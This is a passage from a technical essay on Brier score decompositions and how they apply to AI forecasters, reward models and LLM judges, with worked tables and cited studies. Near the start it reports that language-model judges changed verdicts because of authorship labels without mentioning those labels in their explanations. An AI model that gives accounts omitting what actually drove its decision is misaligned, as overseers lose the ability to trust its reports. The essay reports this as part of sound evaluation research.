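| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 |

(Effects are in percentage points.)

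When the evidence settles the question, these models are almost perfect, and no score could tell them apart. They follow different rules when the sources conflict. Qwen3.8-27B can identify the source with the better record but ignores that record when answering, while GPT-6 Sol always follows it. The conflicting cases have no correct answer, so an evaluator couldn't calculate a Brier score or its components for them.

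These rules partly depend on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues added an explicit principle for weighing evidence, the effect of swapping records rose by 39 points in one Qwen model and 47 in another, compared with presenting the same evidence as a structured record. Accuracy on the settled scenarios stayed at 100%. The results therefore apply to a model with a particular set of instructions, and a developer who rewrites those instructions has to run the experiment again.

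Changing an input can also show that a system relies on something that shouldn't matter. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models chose the better of two stories, each labeled as written by a human or by a language model. GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when the labels credited it to a human and the second to a model, and 62% of the time when the labels were swapped. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 83% and 61%. When the models compared factual explanations instead, swapping the labels changed these rates by only four to six percentage points, so an evaluator who tested only one kind of text would have misjudged the effect on the other.

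Asking the judges what influenced them would not have been a reliable substitute. In similar experiments, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that language models often changed their verdicts in response to such labels without mentioning the labels in their explanations.

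## Measuring the components from limited data

The earlier calculations treated the event frequencies of Systems A and B as exact, but with only 100 real cases those frequencies would be estimates. In about 95% of samples of 50 cases, an event with a true frequency of 70% happens between 29 and 41 times. Murphy's terms square the gaps between frequencies, so these chance deviations don't cancel out. They make a system look worse calibrated than it is and usually make its resolution look better.

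### Bins that are too narrow or too wide

If group k has nₖ cases and a true frequency of fₖ, its observed frequency has a variance of fₖ(1 − fₖ)/nₖ. Weighting each group by its share of the cases shows how much chance adds, on average, to the measured miscalibration:

(1/N) Σ fₖ(1 − fₖ)

The sum has one term per group, so more groups mean more inflation. On 100 cases, the inflation is 0.0042 for System A, whose true miscalibration is zero, and 0.008 for System B, almost as large as its true miscalibration of 0.01. Chance inflates resolution less, by about 0.002 for A and 0.006 for B, because resolution is measured against a base rate calculated from the same cases, and chance variation in those cases partly shifts the base rate too.

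The worst case is when a system never reports the same probability twice and each report gets its own bin. Every event frequency is then 0 or 1, so recalibration appears to make the system perfect, and the measured miscalibration equals the whole score. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, show this with forecasts of quantities. One set of rainfall forecasts had a score of 0.75 and a measured miscalibration of 0.75.

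Wide bins cause the opposite problem, because errors in different directions can cancel inside a bin. They also stop Murphy's three terms from adding up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, supply the missing terms:

Brier score = outcome variance + miscalibration − resolution + V − 2C

V is the average variance of the reports within a bin, and C is the average covariance of reports and outcomes within a bin. Here is System B with its true frequencies and three choices of bins:

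| Bins | Miscalibration | Resolution | V | 2C | Generalised resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per report | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Above and below 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| A single bin | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

*Generalised resolution* is resolution − V + 2C, which makes the Brier score a sum of three terms again. Stephenson and colleagues tested it on 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures. With few bins, the sum of Murphy's three terms exceeded the true Brier score of 0.19 by up to 25%. Generalised resolution varied much less with the number of bins than ordinary resolution did.

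But it can't recover miscalibration that the bins have hidden. With a single bin, System B has no measured miscalibration and a generalised resolution of 0.04, the same as System A, because the penalty for B's exaggeration is now counted in the resolution term.

### Correcting for small groups

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, prove that no decomposition can be free of bias, and offer one with less of it. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes out their formulas. With the observed frequencies as fₖ, the correction starts from

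S = (1/N) Σ fₖ(1 − fₖ) × nₖ/(nₖ − 1)
T = b(1 − b)/(N − 1)

The evaluator subtracts S from miscalibration, subtracts S − T from resolution and adds T to the outcome variance. The total stays the same.

Suppose the 100 cases in the original table for Systems A and B were real data. For B, the four values of fₖ(1 − fₖ) add up to 0.80, so S = 0.80 × (25/24)/100 = 0.0083, and T = 0.25/99 = 0.0025.

| System | Miscalibration | Corrected | Resolution | Corrected |
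|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.0043 | 0.0400 | 0.0382 |
| B | 0.0100 | 0.0017 | 0.0500 | 0.0442 |

Chance alone would produce most of B's apparent miscalibration. The gap between the systems shrinks from 0.01 to 0.006 on both components.

A's corrected miscalibration is negative, though the true value cannot be. Ferro and Fricker recommend an adjustment for such cases, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's code, *Compute Brier score and its decomposition and Brier skill score*, includes one. The adjustment would set A's miscalibration to 0 and its resolution to 0.0425. It would also cut the gap between A and B to 0.0017, so an evaluator comparing systems should keep the negative value.

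The correction reduces the bias of the estimates but not their spread. Siegert simulated 100 samples of 250 forecasts each, with known components. The average error in estimated miscalibration went from 0.0032 to −0.0012, but the standard deviation across samples stayed at about 0.012.

### Isotonic recalibration

When nearly every report is different, the evaluator has to choose bins, and the choice can decide the result. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different reliability diagrams. Their isotonic method lets the data choose:

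1. Sort the cases by report, and start with one group for each distinct report.
2. Wherever a group has a higher event frequency than the group above it, merge the two and calculate their joint frequency.
3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall as the reports rise.
4. Replace each report with the frequency of its final group.
5. Calculate miscalibration and resolution from the issued, recalibrated and base-rate scores, as in Siegert's version of Murphy's decomposition.

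With six cases, it works like this:

| Report | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The event happened when the forecast was 0.3 but not when it was 0.4, so those two forecasts merge. The forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 merge for the same reason. The issued forecasts score 0.220, the recalibrated forecasts score 0.167, and the base rate scores 0.25. Miscalibration is the issued score minus the recalibrated score, or 0.053. Resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, or 0.083.

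Two evaluators with the same data always get the same answer, and neither component can be negative. If the observed frequencies already rise with the reported probabilities, the results equal those of Murphy's decomposition. At Niamey, the leading European weather model had an isotonic resolution of 0.044, better than the 0.032 of a forecast built from past rainfall records. But its miscalibration was worse, at 0.066 against 0.022, and its Brier score of 0.266 was worse than the 0.244 from always reporting the base rate.

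The method still overfits. In the six-case example, it assigns certainty to the lowest and highest reports based on one case each. When reports can take any value, the error in the recalibration curve also shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

### Linear recalibration

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, fit a straight line instead. For the Brier score, the evaluator regresses outcomes on reports by least squares and uses the fitted values as the recalibrated reports. This gives the second version of Theil's decomposition under other names:

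- miscalibration = (sᵣ − ρsₒ)² + bias²
- resolution = ρ²sₒ²

(Both papers call the second term "discrimination", a word kept here for ranking.)

Fitted to System B's true frequencies, the line turns 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.78, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.22. The correct values are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the components come out slightly low, at 0.009 and 0.049 instead of 0.010 and 0.050. But the evaluator estimates only two numbers instead of four, so on 100 cases chance adds about 0.004 to B's measured miscalibration, half as much as before.

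A line suits a system that exaggerates or hedges to a similar degree across the whole range of probabilities. It would miss much of the error in a system that is well calibrated in the middle of the range but far too confident near 0 and 1. Dimitriadis and Puke suggest adding the square of the reported probability, or higher powers, when a line fits badly. A line can also slope downwards, so the stock analyst whose forecasts were backwards gets full credit under this method but none under the isotonic method.

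### Testing for a difference

Dimitriadis and Puke chose a linear fit mainly because it allows significance tests. They argue that isotonic estimates overfit most when a system is close to calibrated, and that nobody has worked out how those estimates behave for forecasts made over time.

To test whether two systems are equally miscalibrated, the evaluator computes each system's loss on each case before and after recalibration. A system's miscalibration is its average drop in loss. The evaluator takes the difference between the two systems' drops on each case and divides the average difference by its standard error. For resolution, the evaluator compares the recalibrated losses directly, because both systems have the same base-rate score. In large samples, estimating the recalibration line adds nothing to the standard error.

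This breaks down when both systems are perfectly calibrated, because estimates that cannot fall below zero don't follow a normal distribution. Dimitriadis and Puke therefore also test each system's component against zero and combine the results:

p = the larger of p(gap) and 2 × the smaller of p(first is zero) and p(second is zero), up to a maximum of 1

The evaluator can then report a difference only if the gap is significant and at least one component is clearly above zero. This test is cautious and sometimes misses real differences.

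Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, advise against choosing models by AUC or the related Gini score, even though AUC needs neither bins nor a line. Building on work by Hand, they show that such measures weight errors according to each model's own predictions, so two models' errors are weighted differently. They prefer Murphy's terms for choosing models, but AUC is still a reasonable description of how well a model ranks cases.

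### Two results from economics

Dimitriadis and Puke compared year-ahead forecasts of US inflation from a survey of professional forecasters and a survey of ordinary consumers over 154 quarters. The professionals' average squared error was lower, but not significantly (p = 0.284), in line with earlier studies. Miscalibration was also similar, but the professionals' resolution was significantly higher (p = 0.037), and the consumers' resolution was not distinguishable from zero.

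A component test can detect a difference that the score test misses, because the score also contains noise from the other component. In simulations where the whole difference lay in one component, the component test detected it more often than the score test did. The inflation result is plausible, since professionals know more, but it is not strong, because correcting for three tests (score, miscalibration and resolution) would raise its p-value from 0.037 to 0.11.

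The second application covers 3,617 trading days of US stock index futures. Its models forecast the variance and the 1% quantile of the next day's return. The 1% quantile is a loss threshold that returns should fall below on one day in a hundred. The HAR model uses prices from within each day, GARCH uses only daily returns, and historical simulation takes a quantile of the last 250 days' returns. The two targets have different loss functions, so only rows with the same target are comparable.

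| Target | Model | Average loss | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | HAR | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 |
| Variance | GARCH | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 |
| 1% quantile | HAR | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 |
| 1% quantile | GARCH | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 |
| 1% quantile | Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 |

For both targets, the model with the best score is the worst calibrated. A standard calibration test rejects HAR's variance forecasts (p = 0.001) but not GARCH's (p = 0.991), although GARCH's loss is significantly higher. Dimitriadis and Puke point out that calibration is easier for forecasts that change little. They criticise banking rules that rely on calibration tests, which could favour historical simulation, the slowest of the three models to react to a crisis.

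### Mixed sets of questions

Murphy's and Yates's terms assume that every case concerns the same kind of event. In a forecasting tournament, one question may ask whether a government will fall and the next which of four candidates will win. Some stay open for a week and others for months, with a new forecast each day. Merkle and Hartman adapt both decompositions in three steps:

1. Weight each daily forecast by 1/(number of questions × days the question was open), so that every question counts equally.
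2. Give every question the same number of options by adding dummy options that always have a probability of 0 and never happen.
3. Shuffle the order of the options within each question, calculate the weighted components, and average the results over many shuffles.

The third step exists because someone has to decide which answer counts as "the event". Swapping "yes" and "no" doesn't change the Brier score, but it changes the base rate and therefore the components.

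Shuffling also changes what resolution means. Suppose the answer to a set of yes-or-no questions is "yes" 10% of the time, and a system always reports 10%. Its resolution is zero under the original labels. After shuffling, half its reports are 0.1 and half are 0.9, all perfectly calibrated, and the base rate is an artificial 50%. Its resolution rises to 0.16 only because its reports reflect how rare "yes" was under the original labels. When questions have a clear status quo, coding a change from it as the event avoids this problem.

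Merkle and Hartman also give intervals for the differences between systems. For the two best-scoring systems, the 90% interval for the gap in resolution ran from 0.003 to 0.050, which excludes zero. But the interval comes from reshuffling the labels on the same 76 questions, so it measures how much the gap depends on labelling, not how much it would vary on new questions.

### Repeated reports are not new cases

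Each system in that comparison made 8,968 daily forecasts, but there were still only 76 questions. The same problem arises when an evaluator runs an AI system ten times on each of 100 questions. More runs average out run-to-run noise, but they provide no new outcomes. If 90% of the variance in scores lies between questions, the 1,000 reports are worth about

1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.9) = 110

independent cases.

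Treating the repeats as separate cases also makes the bias correction too small. If System B gave the same answer on all ten runs, the formula would subtract 0.0008 from its miscalibration instead of 0.0083, because each group would appear to have 250 cases. An evaluator should average the runs on each question first, or calculate standard errors by resampling whole questions with all their reports. Questions that depend on the same election or company's results need the same treatment.

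### How many cases would separate A and B?

Finding no significant difference between two scores does not show that they are equal. Suppose System A's reports are coarser than System B's, so that A reports 0.7 whenever B reports 0.9 or 0.7. When B reports 0.9, its Brier score is better than A's by 0.08 if the event happens and worse by 0.32 if it does not. Over all cases the difference averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.113. On 100 cases, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±0.022, more than twice the true gap in either component.

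To support a claim of equality, the evaluator should choose a margin in advance, such as 0.01, and show that the interval lies entirely inside it.

For the resolution gap, the linear method gives a true difference of 0.009, and the difference in recalibrated loss has a standard deviation of 0.061 per case. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level gives

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.061²/0.009² ≈ 370

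The same approach gives the other entries. The last column assumes that A and B rely on unrelated evidence, so their reports are independent once the outcome is known.

| Goal | A is a coarser version of B | A and B are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Show that scores are equal within 0.01 | 1,100 | 9,000 |
| Detect the gap in miscalibration | 610 | 610 |
| Detect the gap in resolution | 370 | 6,800 |

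Related systems tend to do well and badly on the same cases, which removes much of the noise from a comparison. The miscalibration figure is the same in both columns because recalibration leaves A's reports unchanged, so only B's cases matter. For unrelated systems, an evaluator could therefore establish that B is worse calibrated with far fewer cases than it would take to establish that B has more resolution or that the scores are tied.

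## Evidence from AI forecasters

The argument requires two AI systems with the same score but different score components. Turtel and colleagues came close to deliberately producing such a pair when they trained copies of the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-120B with different scoring rules as rewards.

### One model, five rewards

The questions were about news events from July 2024 to January 2026. One was whether the US would suspend its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 2026. Every copy read the same summaries of articles published before the forecast date. Turtel and colleagues used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. The event being forecast happened in 28.5% of the test questions.

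During training, the model answered each question eight times, and the training procedure made answers more likely if their reward was above the average of the eight and less likely if it was below. All five rewards are strictly proper, but they penalize the same mistakes differently. When an event happens, raising the forecast from 0.01 to 0.10 increases the logarithmic reward ten times as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.5. The ratio is 1.5 for the Brier reward and 0.7 for the spherical reward. The log-trained copy was therefore penalized most heavily for being confidently wrong. Of the other two rewards, Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 0.5.

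In the table, *calibration error* is the average absolute gap between reports and event frequencies in ten bins, whereas miscalibration uses squared gaps. The last three columns, from the bias-information-noise model, show how much each component contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of the untrained model's expected Brier score.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
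|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | | | |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 6.06% | 1.29% | 2.60% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 5.75% | 3.70% | 0.44% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 6.35% | 2.16% | −0.38% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 6.63% | 1.90% | 0.36% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 3.73% | 3.68% | −1.57% |

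The log-trained and Brier-trained copies have almost the same Brier score and nearly identical modelled improvements, at 9.95% and 9.89%. But the Brier-trained copy gained more from information, and the log-trained copy gained more from noise reduction.

One training run per reward could produce a contrast like this by luck, so Turtel and colleagues trained three new copies with each of these two rewards. Both groups had an average AUC of 0.7395, but the average calibration error was 0.0426 for the log-trained copies and 0.0655 for the Brier-trained copies. Compared with the log-trained group, the Brier-trained group gained 2.46% from more information, but lost 2.28% to more noise and 1.19% to more bias. Each difference had a probability above 99.9% under the statistical model.

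That figure overstates the certainty about the rewards themselves. The model assigns one level of bias, information and noise to a whole group, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a fourth copy would differ from the first three. The two groups' calibration errors overlap, ranging from 0.031 to 0.063 in the log-trained group and from 0.059 to 0.073 in the Brier-trained group. Still, the contrast between information and noise appeared in both the original and the new runs, unlike the order of the Brier scores.

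### What "more information" means here

It may seem odd that one group has more information when both rank events above non-events equally well. In the bias-information-noise model, ranking depends on the correlation between a forecaster's signal and the signal that determines the outcome. With information γ and noise δ, this correlation is

γ / √(γ + δ)

A forecaster with more information and enough extra noise therefore has the same AUC as one with less of both. Systems D and E from the earlier example both have a correlation of 0.447, although D has information of 0.2 and no noise, while E has 0.4 of each. But System F, which has the same evidence as D and exaggerates, gets the same estimates as E. So the Brier-trained copies may get more information from the articles and answer less consistently, or they may get the same information and report more extreme probabilities.

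Repeated answers can help here, because averaging them improves E but not F. In the original runs, taking the median of five answers raised the Brier-trained copy's AUC from 0.7511 to 0.7707 and the log-trained copy's from 0.7407 to 0.7521. The gap between them nearly doubled, which suggests that the Brier-trained copy's answers did contain extra information that was partly hidden by noise.

The three-seed check suggests the opposite. For that check, Turtel and colleagues averaged each copy's five answers before fitting the model, which should remove about four-fifths of the run-to-run variance. The Brier-trained group still had more noise, much of which probably repeats from run to run, as overconfidence does. A more direct test would be to average the forecasts of all three copies in each group and compare how well the two averages rank events, but the paper does not report this.

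The Beta(8,8) results show that the statistical model's noise estimate can differ greatly from run-to-run variation. Taking the median of five answers improved the untrained model's Brier score by 0.0073 and the Beta(8,8) copy's by 0.0030. If medians behave roughly like averages, training cut the run-to-run variance by more than half. But the statistical model's noise estimate was higher for the Beta(8,8) copy than for the untrained model.

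Turtel and colleagues report neither Murphy's terms nor Yates's. The test questions have an outcome variance of 0.2038, so resolution exceeds miscalibration by 0.0385 for the log-trained copy and by 0.0390 for the Brier-trained copy, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate either term on its own. Yates's slope and scatter would show directly how much more widely the Brier-trained copies' reported probabilities are spread.

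The copies started from the same weights and read the same articles, so any extra information must come from a different strategy for using that material. The best evidence of different strategies is the length of the answers, which is not a score component. The Brier-trained copy wrote an average of 1,089 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, against 454 for the log-trained copy. This shows a difference in computation, but a longer answer need not weigh the evidence differently. The Beta(8,8) copy wrote the most, 2,692 tokens, and had the worst Brier score of the five.

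These results all come from one base model and one set of questions. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models and whose software produced the questions. A fourth, Satopää, helped create the bias-information-noise model.

### Murphy's terms for remembered events

*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) reports Murphy's terms for recent models, but it tests memory rather than forecasting. The researchers took questions from the prediction market Polymarket that had closed between January 2023 and January 2025, and told each model to use any memory it had of the event.

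| Model | Questions | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | No recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,150 | 0.1017 | 0.0102 | 0.120 | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,150 | 0.1406 | 0.0239 | 0.094 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,150 | 0.0877 | 0.0080 | 0.131 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 993 | 0.0816 | 0.0075 | 0.139 | 21% |

The resolution column is recalculated as outcome variance plus miscalibration minus Brier score, because the paper's printed values, between 0.0022 and 0.0052, are far too small for the three terms to add up to the Brier score. If the mismatch comes from very wide bins, the recalculated figures are generalised resolution, and the printed miscalibration is probably too low.

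The models differ mostly in resolution. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 failed to recall about the same share of events, yet their Brier scores differ by 0.039. Recalibrating both models would remove about a third of that gap. GPT-5.5's lead is harder to interpret because that model was scored on fewer questions, and the missing ones may have been difficult.

No two of these models tie, but two nearly do in the second half of the study, where the models forecast questions that were still open. Because no outcomes were available, Bhaskara and colleagues measured the squared distance between each forecast and the market price. If prices equal the true probabilities, this distance is how much worse the model's expected Brier score is than the market's. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally far from the prices, at 0.0795 and 0.0791, although Gemini had been much better at recalling past events.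 The measure's drawback is that it penalizes a model for using information that the market price doesn't reflect.

Bhaskara and colleagues also found that a model did worse on a question when it misremembered similar past events. For each of the ten most similar events that a model remembered wrongly rather than partly correctly, its squared error was about 0.02 higher. For each one it did not remember at all, the error was about 0.007 higher. This could help explain why two models with similar scores fail on different questions. However, patchy training data on a topic could cause both false memories and bad forecasts, so the finding doesn't prove that one causes the other. On open questions, better recall went with a smaller squared distance from the price, but the link was not significant with a logarithmic measure (p = 0.38).

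### Similar scores on Prophet Arena

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasters on real questions with known outcomes. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, draws on the prediction market Kalshi and gives every model the same news summaries and market prices. The results cover 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sport. A language model also graded the written explanations for 100 of these events. The last column shows its grades, out of 5, for how well the models combined their evidence.

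| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Reasoning grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 4.14 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 3.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 2.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 3.19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 2.29 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have overlapping 95% intervals for the Brier score, but Gemini's calibration error is much larger. By Murphy's identity, if two systems have equal Brier scores, the one with more miscalibration must also have more resolution. So if the two models are tied, Gemini separated the cases better. Likewise, if the market price and Grok 4 are tied, the market price separated the cases better.

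The published Brier scores and calibration errors do not quite fit Murphy's decomposition, which holds exactly only when all its terms use the same weights. Most events include several yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team that could win a championship. The Brier score averages within each event first, so every event counts equally. The calibration error, as Yang and colleagues define it, pools all 72,136 markets, so an event with 50 markets counts 50 times as much as an event with one.

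Yang and colleagues note that two models can reach similar probabilities and scores by very different reasoning, and they offer the grades as evidence. GPT-5's grade was 1.21 points above Sonnet 4's, although their Brier scores were only 0.010 apart. Human raters who checked 170 of the forecasts differed from the grader by less than half a point on average, so the 1.21-point gap probably reflects a real difference in the text, but the 0.26-point gap between Sonnet 4 and Gemini may not. The grades also cover only the models' written explanations, which can leave out what actually moved the forecast.

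Neither Bhaskara and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report slope or scatter for these models. Calibration gets far more attention. For example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, evaluate a forecasting method with seven metrics, four of which measure calibration, including Murphy's miscalibration term. The seven do not include resolution, slope or scatter.

### Level with superforecasters

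By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were roughly as accurate as the best human ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's July comparison with superforecasters, the p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. The institute considers the results more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from statistical series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. On the statistical questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary table. Cassi's system also ranked above them on the platform questions, which no AI system had done before. The platform questions often concern one-off events, for which looking up a base rate is less useful.

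Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts all date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the objection because it sells superforecasts, but the institute concedes the point and has announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

In Wilson's more direct comparison, the professionals' lead over a team of top bots shrank from 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. Four of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every bot. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, rates AI slightly higher, saying that specialised systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions and that general-purpose models are about six months behind.

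ForecastBench scores are comparable only if they come from the same day. Forum analyst Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The index fell because the benchmark adjusts for difficulty and then adds back the average difficulty of the current questions, which had risen.

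### How market prices make systems look alike

Entrants to ForecastBench's main competition see a market price for each market question, usually about ten days old by the time forecasts are due. GPT-4.5 mostly copied this price. A system that does its own research may also forecast close to the price, and its own contribution is then barely visible in the components of its score.

Write m for the price and a for the amount by which a system moves away from it, so that the report is m + a. Compared with submitting the price itself, the system's squared error changes by

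(m + a − o)² − (m − o)² = a² − 2a(o − m)

A system beats the market price only if its adjustments tend to correct the market's errors by enough to outweigh the a² term. If the adjustments are unrelated to those errors, the system's average score is worse than the market's by the average of a². Moving every price up or down by two percentage points at random worsens the average score by only 0.0004.

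Suppose two systems research a question separately, then each give the market price 90% of the weight in their forecast. If their own views are 0.2 and 0.6, their forecasts differ by only 0.04, and the squared difference is a hundredth of that between their own views. Their Brier scores, Murphy's terms and Yates's terms will all be close. Their errors will also be close case by case, so error consistency will suggest a shared strategy. They do share their reliance on the price, but the ways they form their own views may have nothing in common.

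Prices can also produce different components from nearly the same evidence. Yang and colleagues found that models shown a price mostly followed it but gave less extreme probabilities to events that went on to happen. Llama 4 Scout rarely went near certainty even when the market did. Pulling prices towards the middle lowers slope and scatter and changes miscalibration, but leaves resolution as it was. An evaluator could mistake two versions of the same price for two ways of forecasting. (Yang and colleagues made this comparison only for markets that resolved "yes", so it doesn't show whether the models were equally cautious about events that did not happen.)

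Seeing the market price improves scores substantially. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models both with and without the price. Dominus calculated that their typical Brier Index on market questions was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.235, 0.102 and 0.085. Without the price, the models did only slightly better than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25, and even with it they did worse than they would have by copying it.

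Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The test uses the market price from the day forecasts were due, which is newer than the price entrants saw, although Dominus describes the entries as losing to the price they saw. An entry that only copied the older price would score about 0.008 worse than the newer one. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market convincingly, scoring 0.022 and 0.017 better than it on the questions each answered. The superforecasters also had market prices, and one wrote that the current 36% seemed "about right".

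Among 531 entries, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market. That alone doesn't prove that they copied, because about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where any competent forecaster would be close to the market. Some entrants may also have looked up a more recent price themselves.

Scoring only what a system adds to the market price can recover the differences between systems. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) did this for 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The amount of information models added stayed near zero as they grew, while superforecasters added far more in their one round. The paper is a company preprint, released in June before Cassi's system passed the superforecasters on market questions, so its result for frontier models may not hold for the best specialised systems.

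The other way is to withhold the market price, as ForecastBench does on its baseline leaderboard. This works for a model without tools, but Bastani and colleagues point out that a capable model with web access could find the relevant market unprompted. An evaluator who wants to compare how systems forecast therefore also has to keep market prices out of the search results.

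## Reward models and overseers

Before measuring any component, an evaluator has to turn a reward model's scores, or an overseer's one-word verdicts such as "unsafe", into probabilities. That conversion can affect the measured components as much as the system itself does.

### From rewards to preference probabilities

The usual conversion for a pair of answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use it to train reward models for simulated robots. If two answers have rewards R₁ and R₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

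exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

Only the gap between the rewards matters. The number β describes how consistently raters choose the answer with the higher reward.

| Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Changing β is a one-to-one change of scale, so it does not affect hit rate or resolution, but it does change miscalibration, slope and scatter. A reward model therefore has no definite miscalibration until someone chooses β. An evaluator who compares two reward models should either use the β each was trained with or fit β for both on separate pairs, and should report which. Otherwise one model may look overconfident only because its developer used larger numbers.

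### When the preferred answer always comes first

Preference datasets usually store each pair as a "chosen" answer followed by a "rejected" one. If an evaluator keeps that order and asks for the probability that the rater preferred the first answer, the outcome is always 1.

Take a reward model tested on 100 pairs. It gives its favourite a probability of 0.8 in 50 pairs and 0.6 in the other 50. Raters agree with it in 40 of the first 50 and 30 of the second 50, so it is perfectly calibrated. Here are its components with the chosen answer always first, and with the order balanced so that each answer is equally likely to come first:

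| Component | Chosen answer first | Balanced order |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 | 0.5 |
| Outcome variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Miscalibration | 0.20 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.05 |
| Bias | −0.40 | 0 |
| Slope | undefined | 0.20 |
| Scatter | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Swapping the answers leaves the Brier score unchanged, just as swapping "yes" and "no" did for tournament questions. But in the first column every group has an event frequency of 1, so resolution is zero. With no non-events, a slope or an AUC can't be calculated either. The decomposition therefore counts the whole score as miscalibration, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right.

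The remedy is to toss a coin for the order of each pair. With 100 pairs, the base rate will then fall between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Entering every pair in both orders makes it exactly 50%, although the resulting 200 rows still contain only 100 outcomes.

Bias is uninformative for a reward model when each pair is scored in both orders. The two Bradley–Terry probabilities for a pair add up to 1, so the mean reported probability over both orders is 0.5 for every reward model, however bad. Bias is informative for a language model that reads both answers in one prompt, because such a judge may favour a position. If it adds 0.1 to the probability of whichever answer comes first, its bias is +0.1.

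An evaluator can also order the answers in each pair so that bias measures a specific error. Suppose the longer answer always comes first, raters prefer it in 55% of pairs, and the reward model gives it a mean probability of 65%. The bias of +0.10 is then how much the model overestimates raters' preference for longer answers. This ordering also changes the outcome variance and can change resolution, so the components aren't comparable with those from a random order.

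### What a pair of answers cannot show

Suppose one reward model scores two answers to a cooking question at 2 and 1, and two answers to a legal question at 3 and 2. Another reward model gives the same scores for cooking but 8 and 7 for law. The extra 5 points cancel because both legal answers have them, so both models assign a preference probability of 0.73 to the higher-scored answer in each pair (with β = 1) and match on every component.

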